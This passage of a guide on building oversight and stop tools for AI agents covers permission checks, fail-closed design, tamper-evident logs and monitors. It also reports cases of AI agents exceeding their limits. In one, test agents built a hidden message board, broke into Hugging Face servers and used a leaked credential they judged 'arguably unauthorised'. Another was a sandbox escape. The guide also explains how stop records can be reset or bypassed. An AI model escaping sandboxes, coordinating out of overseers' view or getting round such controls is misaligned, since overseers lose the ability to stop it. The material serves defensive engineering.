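2. **Identifier.** Control Room records the job and returns an identifier, which the job's code attaches to every request for model output.
3. **Permission check.** Before the engine fulfils a request, it sends the identifier to Control Room. If the job still has permission, the model generates a response and the engine returns it.
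4. **Stop order.** A person or a monitoring system tells Control Room to stop the job, and Control Room marks the identifier as stopped. The job's code keeps running.
5. **Refusal.** The code requests more output under the same identifier. Control Room denies permission, the engine refuses the request, and the job gets nothing further from the model.

A single job may use several models on several engines. The stop applies to the identifier, so it covers all of them, and the overseer does not have to find each one during an emergency.

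The identifier is also the part builders should copy most carefully. According to ETV Bharat, the job's own code requests the identifier and keeps running after the stop. A company with a similar tool should require a person's approval before a stopped job can register again. Otherwise, the code might obtain a new identifier and carry on.

### The 35-second maximum

OpenAI says a job can keep making progress for at most 35 seconds after Control Room receives a stop order. The Indian Express reports that the delay comes from a caching layer OpenAI added to cope with the volume of requests. A cache stores recent answers and reuses them for a short time. If an engine checks a job's permission one second before an overseer stops the job, the stored permission may let further requests through until it expires. OpenAI says it is working to reduce the delay to zero.

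The invented company's fleet takes about 11.6 actions a second. If an overseer stops all 1,000 agents and the stop takes the full 35 seconds, about 405 more actions get through. A single agent takes about 0.4 actions in that time, so there is roughly a 40 per cent chance that it acts once more. These are upper estimates, because some stored permissions will expire sooner. The extra actions may be a nuisance if the agents are editing files, but could do serious damage if they are deleting customer records.

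The company may not need a cache. If each action takes one request for inference, its tool has to answer about 12 permission checks a second, which an ordinary database can handle. A much larger operation would have to add computing capacity, accept a slower stop, or use stored permissions for routine requests and require a fresh check before anything irreversible.

Railways show another way to manage a delay in stopping. As Perez explains, the physics of braking determines how long a train needs to stop, and no rule can shorten that time. Regulators therefore limit the speed of trains and the distance between them so that trains can stop in time. The company can limit its agents in the same way. If the whole fleet can send only one payment every ten seconds, each of at most €1,000, then at most four payments can leave during a 35-second delay, and the company risks no more than €4,000.

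The 35 seconds begin only when Control Room receives the order, and deciding whether to give it may take much longer. If staff use the full 30 minutes OpenAI allows for judging a severe alert, Control Room's delay is about 2 per cent of the total. A monitor that stops the job automatically could save almost half an hour.

The September sandbox escape shows the same problem. OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop it. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, OpenAI said that "the run did not stop automatically as expected", and staff were unsure whether it should have stopped automatically. Control Room would have let them carry out a decision faster, but only after they had made it.

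### What Control Room does not stop

Control Room acts on only the first route in the invented company's inventory, which is inference. The job's code and any program the agent has already started can keep working through the other routes.

The code might also get decisions from a different model. In the September incident, the agent reached an external chatbot, and Control Room cannot stop inference on other companies' servers. This is another reason to cut an agent's network access together with its inference.

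The tool covers OpenAI's research but not its products. ChatGPT and the service that sells model access to developers run on separate infrastructure, which Raj describes as more centralised and already equipped to take models offline. According to the technology news site CIOL, when the tool was announced, the rule that denies requests during a failure already applied to work on frontier models, and OpenAI expected to extend it to the remaining research jobs within days.

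Control Room also cannot stop an engine that skips the permission check. OpenAI continuously checks for unauthorised engines, partly with AI agents. This is sensible because even one such engine would bypass Control Room without appearing in the central record. The checking agents also need supervision, and conventional software should repeat the most important checks.

CIOL notes that OpenAI has published no independent test of Control Room's performance or assessment of whether someone could bypass it. The company also has not disclosed how often it has used the tool or how many stops followed false alerts. The 35-second figure is therefore OpenAI's own, and outsiders do not know whether it holds when thousands of jobs must stop at once or when part of the network is down. The design is still good because a model cannot produce output on an engine that blocks it, so the stop does not depend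 on trusting the model. It is uncertain, however, whether every engine blocks a model when it should.

### Permission that lapses

A stop order can get lost if the network fails or the receiving server is too busy to process it. If an agent is allowed to run until it receives a stop order, a broken connection leaves it running.

A heartbeat design reverses this by having the oversight tool send a regular signal that renews the agents' permission for a short period. When the signal stops, the permission lapses. Railways have long used a similar device, the dead man's handle, which brakes the train if the driver lets go. Control Room's cached permissions have much the same effect, although the engine requests the renewal instead of waiting for it.

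The builder has to choose how long each permission lasts. A short permission stops agents soon after contact is lost, but it also halts them whenever the tool has a brief fault. The table shows this tradeoff for the invented company, assuming the tool renews every permission once every ten seconds.

| Each permission lasts | Actions the fleet may take after contact is lost | Outage the fleet can always work through |
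|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | About 347 | 20 seconds |
| 5 minutes | About 3,472 | 4 minutes 50 seconds |
| 36 minutes | 25,000 | 35 minutes 50 seconds |

The second column assumes that the connection broke just after a renewal arrived, and the third assumes that it broke just before the next one was due.

Outages of half an hour do happen. OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search* (2025) describes a faulty code change to a cluster of servers that managed other computing work. The cluster mainly handled low-priority jobs, but it also managed some of the inference behind OpenAI's products. One model's service was degraded for about 20 minutes, and ChatGPT searches produced many more errors for about 35 minutes. A 36-minute permission would have let the invented company's agents keep working through a similar fault in its oversight tool, but they could have taken up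 to 25,000 actions that nobody could stop.

That drawback is too serious for most uses. The company would do better to keep permissions short-lived and run the oversight tool on several independent servers, so that long outages are rare. It should also send direct stop orders, which take effect at once when the network works, and rely on the heartbeat when those orders do not arrive.

If a simple timer sends the heartbeats that renew an agent's permission, it will keep renewing that permission even after an overseer has stopped the agent. The program that sends each heartbeat should therefore read the current list of stop orders first. The infrastructure that enforces the time limit should also measure the time, since an agent that could change the clock could extend its own permission.

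Asking a person to renew every permission would prove that an overseer was present, but not that she was paying attention. If each permission lasted 30 seconds, she would have to press a button at least 960 times in an eight-hour shift, and she would soon do it without thinking. It might be more useful for a person to renew a whole project's permission once a day, after reading a report on the project.

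### Whether to fail closed

Control Room fails closed. If a fault or an attack takes it down, engines deny all inference requests until it works again. The Indian Express quotes OpenAI's rule to this effect. The rule is right for research, where a lost hour of training costs money but rarely hurts anyone.

For other work, the builder has to compare the cost of the halt with the harm the tool would have prevented. Suppose an idle agent costs the invented company €20 an hour in lost work. If the oversight tool is down for 35 minutes and the whole fleet halts, the company loses about €11,700. If the agents keep working, they take about 24,300 unsupervised actions. Failing closed is therefore cheaper if the tool normally prevents more than about 48 cents of harm per action.

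That threshold is low. If one action in 100,000 would do €100,000 of harm that the tool could have prevented, the average preventable harm is €1 per action, and the halt costs less than half as much as carrying on. The calculation also covers only accidental outages. If an attacker took the tool down to use the agents while nobody could stop them, the unsupervised actions would be far more dangerous than usual.

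Failing closed lets anyone who can disable the oversight tool halt every agent in the company, which a competitor or an extortionist might want to do. After two or three such outages, managers will also be tempted to add an emergency override that lets agents run without permission, and that override would be the weakest point in the design. Making the oversight tool more reliable removes much of the temptation.

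A halt can itself cause harm when people depend on the agents' work. If an agent directs ambulances, a 35-minute halt could kill someone. The hospital should still deny the model permission when nobody can supervise it, but it needs another way to dispatch ambulances, such as trained staff with a telephone or a simple program with fixed rules. Failing closed is then tolerable because the service continues without the AI system. If no such fallback exists, the hospital depends on a system it cannot safely stop, and it should fix that before deploying the agent.

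### Four kinds of stop and the safe state

Denying permission may leave work in a dangerous condition. In a safe state, the halted system does no further harm, including harm from the halt itself. Perez's four kinds of stop show why a safe state is easy for some machines to reach and hard for others.

**The escalator** is the simple case. The danger is visible, anyone nearby can press the button, and stopping nearly always makes people safer. Even so, engineers use two kinds of stop. A "glide stop" slows the steps gradually for ordinary halts so that riders keep their balance, while the emergency stop is immediate and may make them fall.

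**A process plant** must be shut down in sequence. A refinery or chemical reactor holds material that is hot, under pressure or reacting, and cutting the power at the wrong moment can cause the explosion or leak that the operators wanted to avoid. Engineers therefore decide the order in advance. When sensors detect that a measurement has crossed a limit, a controller operates valves that bring the plant to its safe state. In common practice, a loss of power or signal also drives the plant towards that state, so it both fails closed and fails safely.

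These controllers run on software, so they need protection too. In 2017 investigators found malware, later named Triton, built to reprogram the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant. They discovered it only because it accidentally shut the plant down.

Stopping a train takes coordination. A passenger who sees a danger can raise the alarm, but the driver has to act on it, and controllers have to deal with the trains behind, because a train that stops safely may still cause trouble elsewhere on the line.

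**Distributed agents** combine all these difficulties. Stopping them may require following a set sequence and coordinating several companies. Unlike trains and chemical reactions, which are hard to stop only because of physics, the agents may also act to avoid being stopped.

In the invented company, an agent might be moving customers from an old billing system to a new one. It has deleted a customer's old record and is about to create the new one when an overseer stops it. If the company simply cuts everything, that customer has no account. The machinery standard that Perez cites separates an immediate removal of power from a controlled stop that ends with the removal of power. The company can build the second kind:

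1. The tool cuts the agent's inference and its connections to the outside at once.
2. A fixed program, which uses no AI, completes or reverses the unfinished record. It has 20 seconds.
3. When the program finishes or the 20 seconds are over, the tool ends the agent's remaining processes and cancels its keys.
4. A named employee receives a list of anything the program could not repair.

The agent has no part in this sequence, even though it knows the most about its current task. Letting it finish that task first would make the stop depend on its cooperation again, and a faulty or hostile agent could delay the stop indefinitely by claiming to be in the middle of something delicate. The time limit protects against a similar fault in the repair program.

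Sometimes no quick shutdown sequence can reach a safe state. Perez imagines an agent that controls a country's energy supply and diverts power to its own computing, which takes down the desalination plants that produce most of the drinking water. Halting the agent leaves the plants down, and they take days to return to capacity. The people who run such a system need stored water and a way to restore power by hand, in addition to a stop button.

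Small software agents need much less. An agent that drafts replies for a person to approve is in a safe state as soon as it stops writing, so an elaborate shutdown would only add parts that can fail. Builders should focus on agents that change records, move money or control equipment. For each of these, they can ask what state the agent would leave things in if it suddenly stopped halfway through its longest task.

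### Stops in hardware

Control Room's permission check is software, so someone with enough access might run a model on an engine without the check. A check inside the processor would apply to any software running on it. This is the main attraction of a hardware-level stop, and it matters most when the overseer does not trust the people or programs that control the servers.

In 2025 Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, said that future AI infrastructure would need real-time kill switches built into the hardware, as TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'* reports. He also called for benchmarks, better ways to observe the hardware, and partnerships across the industry, but he did not announce a working device. Perez cites two research papers on the subject, James Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) and Samar Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

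There is little evidence for finished products. The Indian Express mentions in a single clause that Nvidia, Microsoft and CrowdStrike have developed kill switches and other controls since this year's hacking incidents, but it does not describe how any of them works. It also does not establish whether Nvidia's switch is built into the processors the company makes. If the switch is a program, it could have the same weaknesses as any other company's.

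A stop in the processor would also have drawbacks. The processor may have no information about which job or customer a calculation belongs to, so the stop might have to halt everything on the machine. The halt would probably be abrupt, without the sequence of steps that can be needed to reach a safe state. Someone would have to hold the keys to the switch, and anyone who stole them could shut down a hospital's computers or a whole data centre. Chips already in use would lack the feature unless the manufacturer could add it later.

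A company considering such a product should ask whether the stop still works after an intruder has taken over the server's software, and whether it can halt one job without halting the others. It should also ask what happens when the processor loses contact with whoever grants permission, and which outside laboratory has tested the manufacturer's claims. Until a manufacturer can answer with published evidence, the hardware stop the company can count on is the power switch. Because it halts every job on the machine and may destroy the logs, it should be used last, after the other cuts have failed.

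## Keeping the tool intact through restarts, updates and tampering

Except for the power switch, all the hypothetical company's ways of stopping an agent depend on a record of which agents may run. A reset can erase that record or replace it with an older version.

Restarts, restored backups and updates can all reset an oversight tool, and an intruder can cause any of them. No design prevents all of these events, but a well-designed tool preserves stop orders through ordinary restarts and keeps the agents halted whenever it cannot confirm that its record is current.

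### One restart, three designs

Suppose the company's tool numbers every change to its stop orders, limits and settings. The nightly backup runs at midnight, after change 57. At 10:03 an overseer stops agent 417, which is change 58, and her colleagues make two more changes before noon. At 14:00 the tool's server restarts. Whether agent 417 stays stopped depends on how the tool stores its record of changes.

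| Storage | Ordinary restart | Restart from the midnight backup |
|---|---|---|
| Memory only | The list is empty, and agent 417 may run again | The list is empty, and agent 417 may run again |
| Disk | Agent 417 stays stopped | The midnight list loads, and agent 417 may run again |
| Disk, with a counter that can only rise | Agent 417 stays stopped | The backup is at change 57 and the counter at 60, so the tool does not start and every agent stays halted |

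Working memory is lost when the power fails, so the tool has to write each order to disk, and it should do so before it confirms the stop to the overseer. Otherwise, a power cut after the confirmation but before the write could erase an order that the overseer believes is in force.

Even when data is saved to disk, an intruder can replace it with an old copy. The midnight backup is genuine and complete, so it would pass a check for corruption. Encryption doesn't prevent this either. *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (2026) notes that "sealing" data, so that only a particular program on a particular device can decrypt it, does not show whether the data is recent. An intruder can put back yesterday's sealed file without being able to read it.

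A monotonic counter, a number in protected hardware that software can raise but never lower, closes this gap. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (2025) describes how a program uses one. The program condenses its whole state into a short fingerprint, attaches the counter's current value, and signs the two together. When it next loads the state, it checks the signature and compares the attached number with the counter. Because the signature covers the number, nobody without the signing key can relabel change 57 as change 60.

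*Trust Management as a Service* (2020) describes a service called PALÆMON that makes this check at start-up. It compares the version number in its database with a hardware counter and exits unless they match. An oversight tool that did the same and failed closed would halt the company's agents after a bad restore.

The counter can detect that changes 58 to 60 are missing, but the company needs a current copy on another server to recover them. The counter also can't flag an order to resume agent 417 entered by someone with a valid account, because that order would be change 61 and up to date.

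A company can make an empty record less dangerous by storing permissions instead of stop orders. If the tool lets an agent run only when the agent is on a list of permitted agents, a reset that empties the list halts every agent. The tool would still need the counter, because agent 417 is on the midnight list.

### Crashes, moves and duplicate tools

Counters can cause false alarms. A program may raise the counter and then crash before saving the matching state. After the restart, the saved number is lower than the counter, as it would be if someone had restored an old copy. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) points out that the program cannot distinguish the two cases and may report an attack when the server is honest.

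The company should keep its agents halted while somebody investigates. Keeping 1,000 agents idle at €20 an hour each costs €20,000 an hour, so the company should store the change history on several servers to let staff finish the investigation in minutes. The cost does not justify letting the tool accept a lower number automatically, because an intruder could then crash the server and restore whichever list they liked.

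Hardware counters can also be slow and wear out. *CRISP* (2024) reports that these limits made Intel's version impractical and that the counters in Trusted Platform Modules, a common type of security chip, are rather short-lived. A counter in a protected area of flash storage lasts longer. PALÆMON reduces wear by not raising its counter for every update. The invented company can raise its counter only when a stop order, limit or setting changes, perhaps 50 times a day, and record its million daily actions in an ordinary log.

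A counter normally belongs to one machine, so when the company replaces its server, the new counter starts at zero while the record stands at 60. An engineer in a hurry might tell the tool to accept the record anyway, and an intruder could use the same exception to load an old record. *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (2025) describes TALOS, a system that carries the old value across as an offset. The new machine adds 60 to its own count of zero, and the process terminates if the offset does not load correctly.

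The old server must also stop serving requests after the move. If two copies of the tool run at once, an overseer may stop agent 417 on one while the model's gateway checks the agent's permission on the other. The agent would then keep running even though both copies work correctly. PALÆMON therefore allows only one running instance for each cryptographic identity.

### Legitimate, accidental and unauthorised resets

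Companies sometimes need to reset an oversight tool because an update has failed, a disk fault has corrupted its settings, or a new threshold has halted half of their AI systems. An attacker can use the same reset command, so the tool has to check who authorised each reset.

The US standards agency NIST has addressed a similar problem in firmware, the built-in software that starts a computer and runs its components. *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2017), the draft of a standard that NIST published in 2018 as SP 800-193, organises the defences around protection, detection and recovery. Like firmware, an oversight tool depends on a small amount of critical code and data that an attacker might want to return to an earlier state, although the draft was not written for AI oversight.

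Ordinary maintenance causes some of the accidental resets. When an update can't use data from the previous version, Regenscheid accepts resetting the data to its defaults as a last resort. He also warns that a recovery program may erase recent data by restoring a backup. Such a loss is tolerable when it affects an office computer's preferred start-up sequence, but not when it erases a stop order. The company's update program should therefore carry every stop order across or refuse to install the update.

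Regenscheid's draft includes the rule that default settings should be protected as well as code is. An oversight tool should, by default, allow no agent to run. If it ships with everything permitted until someone configures it, anyone who can restore the factory settings can let every agent in the fleet run.

An authorised reset should never lower the counter. Suppose engineers find that change 59 introduced a faulty alert threshold. They can restore the threshold from change 57, record the result as change 61 and keep all current stop orders in force. The history then shows the fault, the repair and the people who approved it. Regenscheid recommends saving a copy of the attacked software before overwriting it, because recovery can destroy evidence. None of the 40 legal instruments that Perez surveyed fully specifies what a company must preserve after a stop.

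The tool can enforce two-person approval by requiring two digital signatures, made with keys that different people hold. This protects only the routes that check for the signatures. A database administrator who can edit the list directly can bypass both approvers. The approvers may also see a false description of what they are signing, so each should use a separate device that displays the changes.

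As a last resort, some machines accept a reset only from a person standing in front of them. A physical button stops an attacker on the network, but Regenscheid warns that a rogue administrator can still press it. He does not count a command from a remote console as physical presence, because malware may be able to imitate the command.

### Signed updates and old versions

A digital signature lets the tool check where an update came from and whether anyone has altered it. The supplier signs the update with a private key, and the tool verifies the signature with the matching public key, which it keeps in protected storage. Verification fails if even one character of the update has changed since it was signed.

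Verification shows that an update is authentic. Regenscheid distinguishes this from authorisation, which is the owner's permission to install the update. A supplier could send the example company a genuine update that erases every stop order because of a programming error. The signature would still be valid, so the company also needs to test and approve the update itself.

Signatures fail when someone steals the private key, because the thief can then sign anything. The company can recover by replacing the public key in the tool, but Regenscheid notes that a replaceable key may also be easier to tamper with. A permanent public key avoids that risk but leaves no simple remedy if the private key is stolen.

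Settings need similar checks. The draft standard allows changes to critical data only through defined interfaces, with an administrator's authorisation, and after a check that the new values are well-formed. If the alert threshold can range from 0 to 100, a format check will reject 400 but accept 100, which may silence nearly every alert. A person still has to judge what the new setting would do.

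An old update keeps its valid signature after engineers have found a serious flaw in it. An intruder might reinstall it to bring the flaw back. The usual defence is a minimum version number that the tool refuses to go below, and MITRE, an American research organisation, describes two ways of raising it:

- **Automatic.** The minimum rises as soon as the new version has started successfully. The old version is never available to an attacker after that, but neither is it available to an engineer who discovers a fault the next day.
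- **On command.** The minimum rises when an authorised management service sends a message. Engineers can go back until then, and so can an intruder.

Neither method stops a supplier from giving old code a new version number. For the company, raising the minimum on command is probably better, because a broken oversight tool would halt 1,000 agents and staff would need a working version quickly. The company should send the command by a set deadline, such as 48 hours after installation, or it may never be sent. Engineers should also check which version the automatic recovery program installs, because Regenscheid describes a cycle in which recovery keeps reinstalling a version that attackers have already compromised.

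### Attestation

Attestation is a device's cryptographic proof of which software it runs. When the device starts, a small trusted component computes a hash of the next program before running it. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the program changes. Each program then hashes the next one before running it, and protected hardware stores the hashes. When another machine requests proof, the hardware signs the hashes together with a random number from the request, so that nobody can reuse an old answer.

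The gateway that passes agents' requests to the model could require this proof from the oversight tool every hour and block all requests if the hashes are wrong. This would expose a common form of subversion, in which someone replaces the tool with a lookalike that approves everything. The gateway has to do the checking because the replacement could falsely report that it had passed.

Attestation identifies a program but doesn't show that the program is any good. If the approved version has a flaw, every device running it still passes. The hashes are also taken at start-up, so they may miss changes an intruder later makes to the program in memory. The chain rests on a component that nothing beneath it can check. Regenscheid calls this component a root of trust, which people have to trust "because its misbehavior cannot be detected".

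A tool that has been reset can also pass attestation, because it would still produce a valid proof if it ran the correct software with the midnight list of stop orders. The company can fix this by including the current change number in the signed answer and having the gateway compare it with the last number it received.

### The hash chain

An append-only log lets people add records but not change or remove old ones. Software can't stop someone who controls the disk from rewriting the log, so engineers usually try to make any rewriting detectable.

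The basic method is a hash chain. As *Authenticated Append-only Skip Lists* describes it, the program computes each record's hash from the record's own content and the hash before it:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, rₙ)

Here rₙ is the new record, hₙ₋₁ is the previous hash, and H is the hash function. A toy version of H multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the number of the stopped agent, and keeps the last three digits, with the chain starting from 0. This function is far too simple for a real log, which needs one where nobody can find two inputs with the same hash.

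| Record | Original log | Log without the stop of agent 88 |
|---|---|---|
| Stop agent 417 | 7 × 0 + 417 = 417 | 417 |
| Stop agent 88 | 7 × 417 + 88 = 3007, so 007 | (removed) |
| Stop agent 902 | 7 × 7 + 902 = 951 | 7 × 417 + 902 = 3821, so 821 |

If an intruder deletes only the order against agent 88, the last record still has the hash 951, but anyone who recomputes it gets 821. A careful intruder will also replace 951 with 821. The shortened log is then consistent throughout, and checking the log alone will not reveal the deletion.

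The company can detect this change only if it has kept a copy of the number 951 somewhere the intruder can't reach. The copy should include the number of records and go to a system with different administrators. If the tool sends a copy every minute, an intruder can rewrite at most the last minute of records without contradicting a copy. The company's agents take about 694 actions in that time. Stop orders are rare enough for the tool to send a new copy after each one.

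*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which proposes tamper-evident records for AI agents, shows why it matters who keeps the records. Amazon's CloudTrail service uses hashes to protect its cloud customers' logs, but a customer has to trust Amazon as the operator. That is reasonable when the customer suspects its own staff, but not when it is in a dispute with Amazon.

#### Protecting records made before a break-in

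*An online algorithm for generating fractal hash chains* (2007) describes a log that Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey designed for a machine that an attacker may eventually control. A separate trusted server holds a secret starting value. As the log grows, the logging machine hashes its current secret to get the next one, then deletes the old one. Hashing works only in one direction, so an intruder who arrives at 14:00 finds the 14:00 secret but cannot work back to the one from 10:03. The trusted server can regenerate every secret from the starting value and check the old records.

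The intruder can still destroy the log or write whatever he likes in it from 14:00 onwards, but he can't alter the record of the morning's stop without the trusted server detecting it. For the invented company, this would preserve the evidence that an overseer stopped agent 417, even if the intruder has since let it run again.

#### Checking a million records

A simple chain is slow to check. To confirm that an early record belongs to the log, an auditor has to recompute every hash from that record to the end, up to a million for one day of the company's actions.

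In 2009, Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach proposed a faster structure based on a Merkle tree, which *PDFS* (2018) explains. The program hashes each record, then keeps hashing the results in pairs until one hash, the root, remains. To prove that a record is present, the log's operator supplies only the hashes needed to recompute the path from that record to the root. A proof needs about 20 hashes for a day's log of one million records, and about 29 for a year's log of 365 million.

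The operator must also prove that today's log contains everything in yesterday's. The operator adds new records on the right side of the tree, so an auditor who has kept yesterday's root can check this without reading the whole log, as *SoK* (2023), a survey of such logs, explains. Certificate Transparency uses this method to audit the certificates that identify websites. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) cites this use as proof that the method works at internet scale.

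These structures show whether someone has changed a record after it was entered. They can't show that the record was true or that the log includes every event. An operator might also show one version of the log to the company and another to its auditor, so people who hold copies of the root should compare them.

### Two safeguards that share a fault

Counters, signatures, attestation and logs each have gaps, so a company will want several safeguards. A second safeguard adds less protection if it fails for the same reasons as the first.

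Suppose each of two safeguards fails once in 100 demands, where a demand is an occasion on which the company needs it to work. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 demands. Now suppose that 10 per cent of each safeguard's failures come from a common cause that disables both. Reliability engineers use a simple formula, the beta-factor model:

P = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

P is the probability that both fail on a given demand, p is the probability that each one fails, and β is the share of failures with a common cause. With p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the common cause contributes 0.001 and independent failures contribute 0.000081, so P is 0.001081, or about once in 925 demands. This is almost eleven times the 0.0001 that would result if all failures were independent.

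| Share of failures with a common cause | Both safeguards fail once in |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10,000 demands |
| 1% | 5,050 demands |
| 10% | 925 demands |
| 20% | 484 demands |
| 100% | 100 demands |

A third safeguard of the same kind would hardly help. If the common cause disables all three, they would fail together once in 999 demands, compared with once in 925 for two. Cutting the shared failures from 10 per cent to 1 per cent would help far more, and the company would have only two safeguards to maintain.

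The formula assumes that both safeguards are equally reliable, that a common cause always disables both, and that all other failures are independent. It also needs a value for β, which few companies have the data to estimate for a new software tool. The figures are most useful for comparing designs. They are of little use for estimating the risk from a deliberate attacker, who can make both safeguards fail at once.

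Two people who must both approve a reset can also make the same mistake. Suppose each accepts one bad request in 50. If a tenth of each person's errors have a shared cause, such as a misleading description on both screens, both will accept about one bad request in 430. If their errors were independent, both would accept one in 2,500.

To find such causes, the company can take each thing its safeguards share and work out what it would lose if that thing failed or an intruder took it over.

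| Shared item | What the company could lose at once |
|---|---|
| One administrator account | The tool, its backups and the outside copy of the latest hash |
| One cloud provider | The tool and the spare servers meant to replace it |
| One software library | Every gateway that uses it to verify signatures |
| One clock | Time limits on permissions and the order of events in the logs |
| One AI model in two monitors | Both monitors, if the model has a blind spot |

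Engineers in other industries have long worked this way. IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in process plants, calls for the safety system to be separate enough from the plant's ordinary controls that a fault in them does not compromise it. It also requires designers to assess whether a single cause could make more than one layer of protection fail. A typical concern is a sensor used both to regulate pressure and to trigger the emergency shutdown. If it sticks at a normal reading, the pressure can rise without starting the shutdown.

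Separation has to withstand intruders as well as faults, since attackers reached a plant's safety controllers in 2017. Keeping intruders out is harder for an oversight tool when the system it supervises is good at finding weaknesses in software.

### OpenAI's isolation rules

OpenAI adopted a similar principle after the attack on Hugging Face. Its models had exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure to reach the internet, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Sharing one service among many jobs is convenient, but a single weakness in that service can break the isolation of every job that uses it.

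OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes network controls designed so that breaking into one job or one supporting service "does not, by itself, allow for unauthorized access to the internet" or to other internal networks. An intruder or a model would have to get through at least one more barrier.

OpenAI also removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced standing privileges, which are access rights that people or programs keep even when they don't need them. Both measures lower β. Without them, one stolen password might defeat both the first barrier and the second.

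The rules also cover software that only processes a model's output, because the output might compromise it. This precaution is useful for oversight tools because they have to read what agents write. For example, the program that displays an agent's log should not have permission to delete stop orders.

The change interrupted research and training. OpenAI first paused inference on its most capable models in research jobs that could run code or use tools with internet access. It then allowed code to run again in a more limited way and examined the jobs one by one. On 18 August, many jobs involving Astra, its most capable model in cybersecurity, were still waiting to meet the new standard. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted its large training run on 28 August, after putting the new requirements in place.

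The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that the September sandbox escape followed within weeks, when a research model exploited a configuration error. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models, then resumed on 1 October with them disconnected from the internet. The August rule, as OpenAI worded it, concerns a single compromise. A single mistake by an engineer can open the same route, so a company that copies the rule should extend it to mistakes and test the settings after every change.

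## Detecting trouble early enough to act

An oversight tool that keeps every stop order through a restart is still useless if nobody notices which agent to stop. The time available to notice depends on how fast the agent can do harm, so a builder should estimate that time before choosing a monitor.

### The time budget

Overseers can prevent a harm only if

T(detect) + T(decide) + T(stop) < T(harm)

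T(detect) is the time from the first step that a monitor could recognise as trouble until an alert reaches someone who can act on it. T(decide) runs from that alert until the person or a fixed rule orders a stop, and T(stop) runs from the order until the agent can do nothing more. T(harm) is the time from the first recognisable step until irreversible damage occurs.

Suppose one of the invented company's agents starts collecting customer records at 10:00 and will send them to an outside address at 10:30. An alert reaches the overseer at 10:15, she orders a stop at 10:35, and the stop takes 35 seconds, the maximum OpenAI gives for Control Room. By then the records have been gone for more than five minutes, so even an instant stop would have been too late. If she had ordered the stop six minutes earlier, it would have taken effect before the agent sent the records.

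The company can also lengthen the time to harm, for example by limiting how many records an agent may read per minute. If collecting the records then takes an hour, an overseer who responds no faster than before stops the agent with 24 minutes to spare. For harms that take a second or less, such as deleting a database, only a limit set in advance can help.

### The warnings before the attack on Hugging Face

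In the best-documented loss of control so far, the overseers had weeks to act. OpenAI was testing how well supposedly isolated agents could attack software. According to OpenAI, its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some tasks may have had no solution. The agents rarely gave up. They had improvised a message board in a shared service, and 93 per cent of the tasks they discussed there during the incident were among those 198. Some agents then looked for answers outside the company, and between 11 and 13 July 2026 they broke into Hugging Face and ran code on 41 of its servers.

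OpenAI's technical report on the incident shows that staff had noticed parts of this behaviour well before the breach.

| Date | What staff noticed | What they did | Days before the breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent using the message board, and internet access that OpenAI had not allowed | The report describes no stop | 46 |
| 27 June | A security alert, which responders traced to agents using the board during the test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop | 14 |
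| 5 July | After an outage, signs that someone had taken administrator control of the shared service | They took the service offline, repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July | 6 |

The repair erased the message board as a side effect, but the agents had a new one by 8 July. The leaders handling the outage didn't know that the board existed or why it mattered. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. OpenAI began a wider investigation only on 19 July, after another security alert, and connected its agents to the breach the next day.

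Detection was slow in places, but decisions about the response caused more of the delay. Responders had a correct alert with two weeks left and let the test continue. They did not treat the alert as an emergency, perhaps because a test that asks agents to attack software produces suspicious traffic even when it goes as planned. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* relays a Reuters account that employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the data from such tests.

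OpenAI concedes in its blog post that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but writes "could have" in its technical report. "Should" is fairer, because the responders knew by 27 June that the agents were communicating. OpenAI now plans to define which behaviours staff must escalate and who may stop a run or approve its restart.

The repair in early July closed the routes that staff had found, but it did nothing about the agents' tendency to look for others. If the invented company finds that an agent has escaped its limits, it should keep similar agents halted until somebody has both closed the route and explained the behaviour.

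### What monitors read

OpenAI had monitors that read its models' reasoning, but it did not run them on these tests. The monitors would have had more evidence than the security tools did, because a monitor can use four kinds of evidence.

The most obvious evidence to monitor is the agent's actions, including its commands, messages and edits. Every agent produces these, but their purpose is often unclear. For example, an agent that opens 500 customer records may be preparing a report or planning to leak the data.

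The chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers or acts, can settle that doubt. During the attack on Hugging Face, one agent wrote that it was using a leaked credential against another company and that this was arguably unauthorised, but that it still wanted the solution. But a model may also leave its purpose out of its reasoning text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that a model's reasoning is not always an accurate picture of its motives, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

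A monitor can also read a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. A probe is a small classifier trained to recognise patterns in these numbers. Probes need little extra computation because the model has already produced the activations. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and Google DeepMind use probes as a first stage in a related task, catching users' attempts to get round a model's safeguards. For that task, probes need orders of magnitude less computation than classifiers built on language models. It is less clear how well probes recognise misbehaviour that differs from their training examples. Companies that rent a model also usually have no access to its activations.

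Finally, networks and servers keep their own logs. An agent has more trouble giving a false account in these because it does not write them. An alert about unusual account activity led OpenAI to the attack on 19 July. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, says in IT Brew's *OpenAI’s cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox—and caused chaos* that the volume of these logs is too much for any one human, and suggests having language models read them continuously.

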